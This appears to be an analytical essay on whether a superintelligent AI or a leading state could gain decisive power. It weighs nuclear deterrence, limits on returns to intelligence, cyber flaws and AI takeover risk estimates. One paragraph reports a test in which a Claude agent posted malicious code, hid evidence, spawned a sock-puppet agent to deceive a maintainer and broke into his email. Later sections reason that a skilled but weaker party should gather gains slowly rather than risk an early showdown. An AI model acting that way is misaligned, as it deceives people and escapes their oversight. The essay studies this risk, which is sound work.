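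In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), readers disagreed about whether the United States could have used its first few atomic bombs to dominate the world. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If so, the United States needed a large number of bombs as well as the knowledge of how to build them, and the plants that produced them took years to build and run.

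One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. It would produce $10 trillion, about an eighth of the total at the time. A company that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same figure.

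Christiano also thought that a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have many of its assets taken by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He thought the most realistic route to dominance was a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company could go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%.

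Another reader objected that the project need not outproduce everyone, because matching a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. That would take less output, but those armies include nuclear forces, which can deter even a much richer opponent.

### Nuclear weapons as a way to hold a draw

A weaker state can avoid defeat if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, much as a chess player can hold a draw with a fortress. Strategists call this a secure second-strike capability.

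*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a ceiling on coercion. The United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but can't impose its will on it, because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The outcome of a crisis depends less on which side is stronger than on the "balance of nerves", or which side is more willing to risk nuclear war over what it cares about. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think the stakes of the AI race depend on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. An article in Lawfare likewise calls deterrence, rather than AI itself, the most important element of that race.

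To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy or disable almost every weapon its rival has. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons, each able to destroy a city, and the attacker has an independent chance p of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
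| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Returns to better targeting are almost flat at first and then rise steeply. Raising the chance of destroying each weapon from 50% to 90% still leaves the attacker with almost no chance of destroying all 100, so an observer might wrongly conclude that further improvement would be useless too. The defender can respond by building more weapons. If the defender has 200 instead of 100, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has only a 13% chance of destroying them all.

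The chances of destroying each weapon might not be independent. A single mistake in the attacker's plan could spare dozens of them, while an attack on the system that transmits launch orders might disable them all. AI could plausibly help an attacker recognise mobile missile launchers and combine data from many sensors to track submarines. But nobody can test a first strike on the actual target, as Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in a summary. Without such a test, an attacker can hardly tell a 99% chance of destroying each weapon from a 90% chance. Better simulations could reduce that uncertainty, but they would rest on guesses about forces that the rival is trying to hide.

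*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a first strike feasible. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, describes how AI-assisted research might lead to systems that find submarines and mobile launchers and guide missiles more precisely. A state that could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once, without suffering unacceptable damage, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

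The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* stresses that rivals need time to respond. In its hypothetical example, the United States acquires a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. The United States would then have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, weapons developed slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. The essay warns that AI could speed up military research too much for that to continue.

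Faster weapons research could give an attacker a decisive advantage, and this is a serious possibility. But the attacker would still have to build sensors and missiles in large numbers without its rival noticing, while the rival could disperse the weapons it already has. A lead in design would be most dangerous if using it required little new hardware, for example if it exposed a flaw in the rival's command system.

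A weaker state could also act before the leader is ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a stand-off in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. Sabotage would stop a leader that was still getting ahead, provided its rivals recognised the danger in time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that they would recognise the critical threshold in advance. In Bostrom's example, they would have three months between the start of rapid self-improvement and superintelligence.

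Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence won't stop a race in which the winner takes everything, because each side would accept even a high risk of catastrophe over certain defeat. That conclusion no longer follows if second strikes stay secure, since the winner then can't take everything and coming second is much less frightening. States may still race, however, if they believe the winner would take everything.

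### Choosing a domain with headroom

An AI attacker that predicted storms and elections no better than people could still base its plans on abilities where returns haven't saturated. Barak and Edelman mainly doubt two of Bostrom's six superpowers, strategy and social manipulation. They expect AI to do well at hacking, technology research and economic work, which they regard as jobs for engineers and scientists rather than leaders. Bostrom thinks one such ability could help an AI acquire what it lacks, since a skilled hacker can steal money and computing power.

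Software security seems to have a lot of headroom. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws since the start of the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models.

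Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they then have to repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A more intelligent attacker can gain a great deal while such a backlog lasts.

There is still a ceiling in principle, because a program without flaws offers an attacker nothing to exploit. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools will greatly expand the range of software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. Greater intelligence would not help an attacker break such a program, just as it cannot help a tic-tac-toe player beat correct defence, but the attacker could still try to deceive someone who has the password.

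People may also be far below a ceiling that matters only for machines. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no ceiling at the human level and gives Go as an example. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This shows that people can be much further from the ceiling than they think, but not that they are in every domain. In forecasting, the best systems have so far only matched the best people.

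An AI could also have serious weaknesses and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that the engine misjudges some fortresses that a beginner would recognise as draws. Its rating is still over 800 points above the human record, and people can't force it into those positions often enough to avoid losing. In Go, people could exploit a repeatable weakness in KataGo once a program had found it. An AI's weaknesses therefore protect people only if they can find them and steer the contest towards them.

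Even ordinary tricks, which don't require exact predictions of what people will do, may be enough. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an incident that Christiano described in a lecture, from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code on a public software site, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product to make the request look reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

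The participants in the 2014 discussion debated a much larger example, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. JoshuaFox argued that a few hundred men with superior technology had defeated millions on two occasions. Others replied that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which local people had no immunity, and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also recruit allies, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. The conquests show that an invader can win with other people's forces, but they are poor evidence of what intelligence alone can do, because the diseases killed enormous numbers of people without any planning.

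### Speed and numbers of copies

A machine can also gain an advantage by thinking faster or running more copies of itself. These are gains in resources rather than returns to intelligence in the strict sense, so a ceiling on the quality of its thought doesn't limit them. An AI that works 50 times as fast as a person can do about a year's thinking in a week, even if none of its ideas is better than a person's.

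Second Thoughts adds that AI workers would not get tired or distracted, and that a team could copy a member whose specialist knowledge the others need. Together, these advantages might make AIs several times as productive as equally intelligent people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a much larger effect, in which AI research labour compresses decades of progress into years or months. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, and concludes that those with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it.

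How much extra copies of an AI help depends on whether they can divide up the work. A million copies can examine a million programs for flaws in the time one copy takes to examine one, but they can't shorten a five-year drug trial. Second Thoughts makes the same point about a project staffed by a million Einsteins, who would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Billions of automated scientists could therefore produce a huge lead in software or mathematics well before they produced a comparable lead in weapons.

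### The same gap in skill in three contests

An invented example shows how much the kind of contest matters. Suppose one side has a fixed advantage in skill and, with equal forces, wins 60% of the rounds that don't end in a draw.

In a contest with as many draws as top correspondence chess, 98% of rounds are drawn. A 100-round match then has only about two decisive rounds, and the more skilled side often fails to win more of them than its opponent. If luck still affects every round but none is drawn, a side with the same advantage in skill almost always wins more of the 100 rounds than its opponent.

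Now suppose the more skilled side has only 10 of 100 units of force and must fight a single battle for everything. A simple assumption is that its odds equal its advantage in skill multiplied by the ratio of forces:

(60/40) × (10/90) = 1/6.

That is one win for every six losses, a 14% chance of victory. Without any advantage in skill, the chance would be 10%.

| Contest | More skilled side ahead | Level | Behind |
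|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds, equal forces, 98% draws | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 100 rounds, equal forces, no draws | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| One battle, 10 units against 90 | 14% | – | 86% |

If the side with 10 units could instead fight for one unit at a time, and kept a 60% chance of winning each round that wasn't a draw, it would win everything 98% of the time, as in gambler's ruin. This would take about 440 rounds on average, or 22,000 if 98% of rounds were draws. Draws at that rate wouldn't reduce its chance of winning everything, but they would give its opponents 50 times as long to catch up, find allies or end the contest.

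A party with more skill than force should therefore avoid an early showdown and collect small gains, perhaps through trade or theft. To win the single battle half the time, the side with 10 units would need enough skill to win 90% of decisive rounds when forces are equal. So a sudden, open takeover needs a much larger gap in intelligence than a gradual one, or a weapon that cancels the other side's advantage in force.

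### One AI against humanity and rival AIs

Ceilings limit a leader's advantage most when its rivals are also near the ceiling. Suppose the best possible result in some domain is 100, and the leading AI scores 95, a rival AI 90 and people without AI 40. Further improvement can never put the leader more than 10 points ahead of the rival, but it is already 55 points ahead of people without AI. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead, the leader could still pull far ahead of the rival, even though they are nearly level today.

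A state that hopes to dominate other states is in the first situation if the others' AI is nearly as good as its own. Theft can help the others keep up. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He worries that if the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary with the stolen methods could race ahead, so he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

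Rival AIs that keep each other in check don't necessarily protect people. Two equally strong AIs could agree to divide what people now control. Systems trained in similar ways might share faults, like correspondence chess players who all consult the same few engines. A balance between AIs helps people only if at least some of the strong ones act in people's interests.

If people have no AI they can rely on, a conflict between one AI and humanity resembles a chess game between Stockfish and an unaided player, except that people start with nearly all the pieces. Nuclear weapons may be little help, because a threat to retaliate works against an opponent that can be found and has something to lose, and an AI might run on computers in many countries, including the ones it threatened.

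Barak and Edelman want people to rely on AI for short tasks, whose results people can check. They note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though discovering it took a scientific revolution. Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is much less confident that people can supervise AI. Field reports that in November 2026 he compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult, and said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

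Each view is plausible for some tasks. A person can trust a computer-checked proof they couldn't have found themselves. But by Barak and Edelman's own account, nobody can judge a ten-year strategy before it has played out, so people who let an AI choose one would have to take it on trust. Limiting AI to short tasks avoids this problem only if competitors gain little by giving it longer ones.

### Disagreement about the next few years

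In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the US military. Christiano considers a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

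He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September but was speaking as a private citizen (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

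Christiano's figures are personal judgements, not the output of a model, and they reflect a change in his views. In the 2014 discussion, he thought AI would lead to a decisive strategic advantage mainly if its abilities jumped suddenly while the world was unprepared, and he said he would be surprised if that were still the case by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He now points to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and says the companies would need at least several months to fix their security.

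In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of this transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on rather than fixed limits, and ask how regulators could make testing faster.

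They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence about a kind of work that benchmarks seldom cover, although the models tested will soon be out of date. Most of the hundreds of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano came from tasks with checkable answers.

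Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, instead of depending entirely on well-behaved AI. Slow institutions would delay the step in Bostrom's argument from a lead in AI to real power, and resilience would make that power harder to use.

Slow institutions restrain a company that needs customers, permits and trained staff more than they would restrain an AI that ignored the rules. For example, an AI could break into a hospital's network unnoticed even if the hospital had refused to adopt it. An AI in control would still need power stations, chip factories and people to run them, at least until it had machines that could do the work. Under Christiano's definition, however, a takeover requires only that AI be able to give those people orders, not that it replace them.
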